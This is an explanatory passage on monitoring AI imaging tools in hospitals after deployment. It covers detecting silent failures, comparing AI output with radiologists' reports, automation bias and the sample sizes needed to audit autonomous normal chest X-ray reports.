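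The weekly check found that two algorithms had stopped running. One maps nerve fibres in the brain, and it no longer received images because someone had changed the description that the routing software looked for. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the hospital's computer systems had disconnected it. Counting runs works well for algorithms like these, which normally run about 30 times a week. But Mayo's least used algorithm averages three runs a week and would have no runs in about one week in 20 by chance.

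Another fault, in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took longer to explain. The algorithm kept failing during 2024, and preparing a case took a median of 44 minutes without it, compared with 19 minutes with it. Each failure looked different until the annual review showed that most came from a new type of CT scanner, whose images were often too large or too finely sliced. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began work on a new model.

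These are real faults in live service, which no simulation can provide. But in all three cases the algorithm produced no output, which is easier to notice than a wrong result in the usual format. Mayo relies largely on staff to report or correct wrong results. Cook and colleagues give no detection rate, and without planted faults or a check of randomly chosen outputs they could not have calculated one.

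The programme at Stanford Health Care emphasises the response more. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The plans also cover whether a system still benefits clinicians and patients. The third programme, at the diagnostics company Unilabs, tracks technical reliability and how readers use the AI.

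### Monitoring without confirmed diagnoses

Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis late or never. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, propose several substitutes:

- Software can compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final report and count the disagreements.
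- It can check the information stored with each image, such as the scanner's manufacturer, the protocol and the patient's age, against the conditions for which the vendor designed the tool.
- Staff can test the tool on a new set of local cases at least once a year, and whenever the vendor releases a new version.
- Hospitals can pool their results in a registry, so that each can compare its own figures with those of others.

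Comparing results with reports is cheap and fast, and can help locate a fault. If disagreements rise only for images from one CT scanner, and only since its last software upgrade, the upgrade is probably the cause. But the method doesn't work for measurements that people can't easily repeat, or for risk scores, which only later events can confirm. Brady and colleagues also expect continuous monitoring to be too expensive for most institutions to develop themselves.

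The radiologist's report is also not independent if the radiologist has seen the AI's answer. Suppose the AI misses 10 bleeds, and the radiologist, reassured by its answer, overlooks four of them. The comparison then shows six misses instead of 10. If radiologists rely on the AI more over time, disagreements will fall and the AI will appear to improve. A hospital can avoid this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answers.

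Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends a stronger standard in its newer guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Departments should ideally compare the AI's results with pathology or the patient's final outcome, and use the radiologist's report or follow-up scans as alternatives. The College also advises them to track disagreements between AI and staff, and to be especially watchful after changes to the model, the scanners or the image-processing software.

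Once AI reports on images without a radiologist, its findings can no longer be compared with a radiologist's report. Incident reports are unlikely to be enough, because staff seldom file them for medical devices. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that an AI tool judges to be normal. The sample would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the "normal" X-rays contain a missed abnormality, radiologists would have to read 299 of them without finding one.
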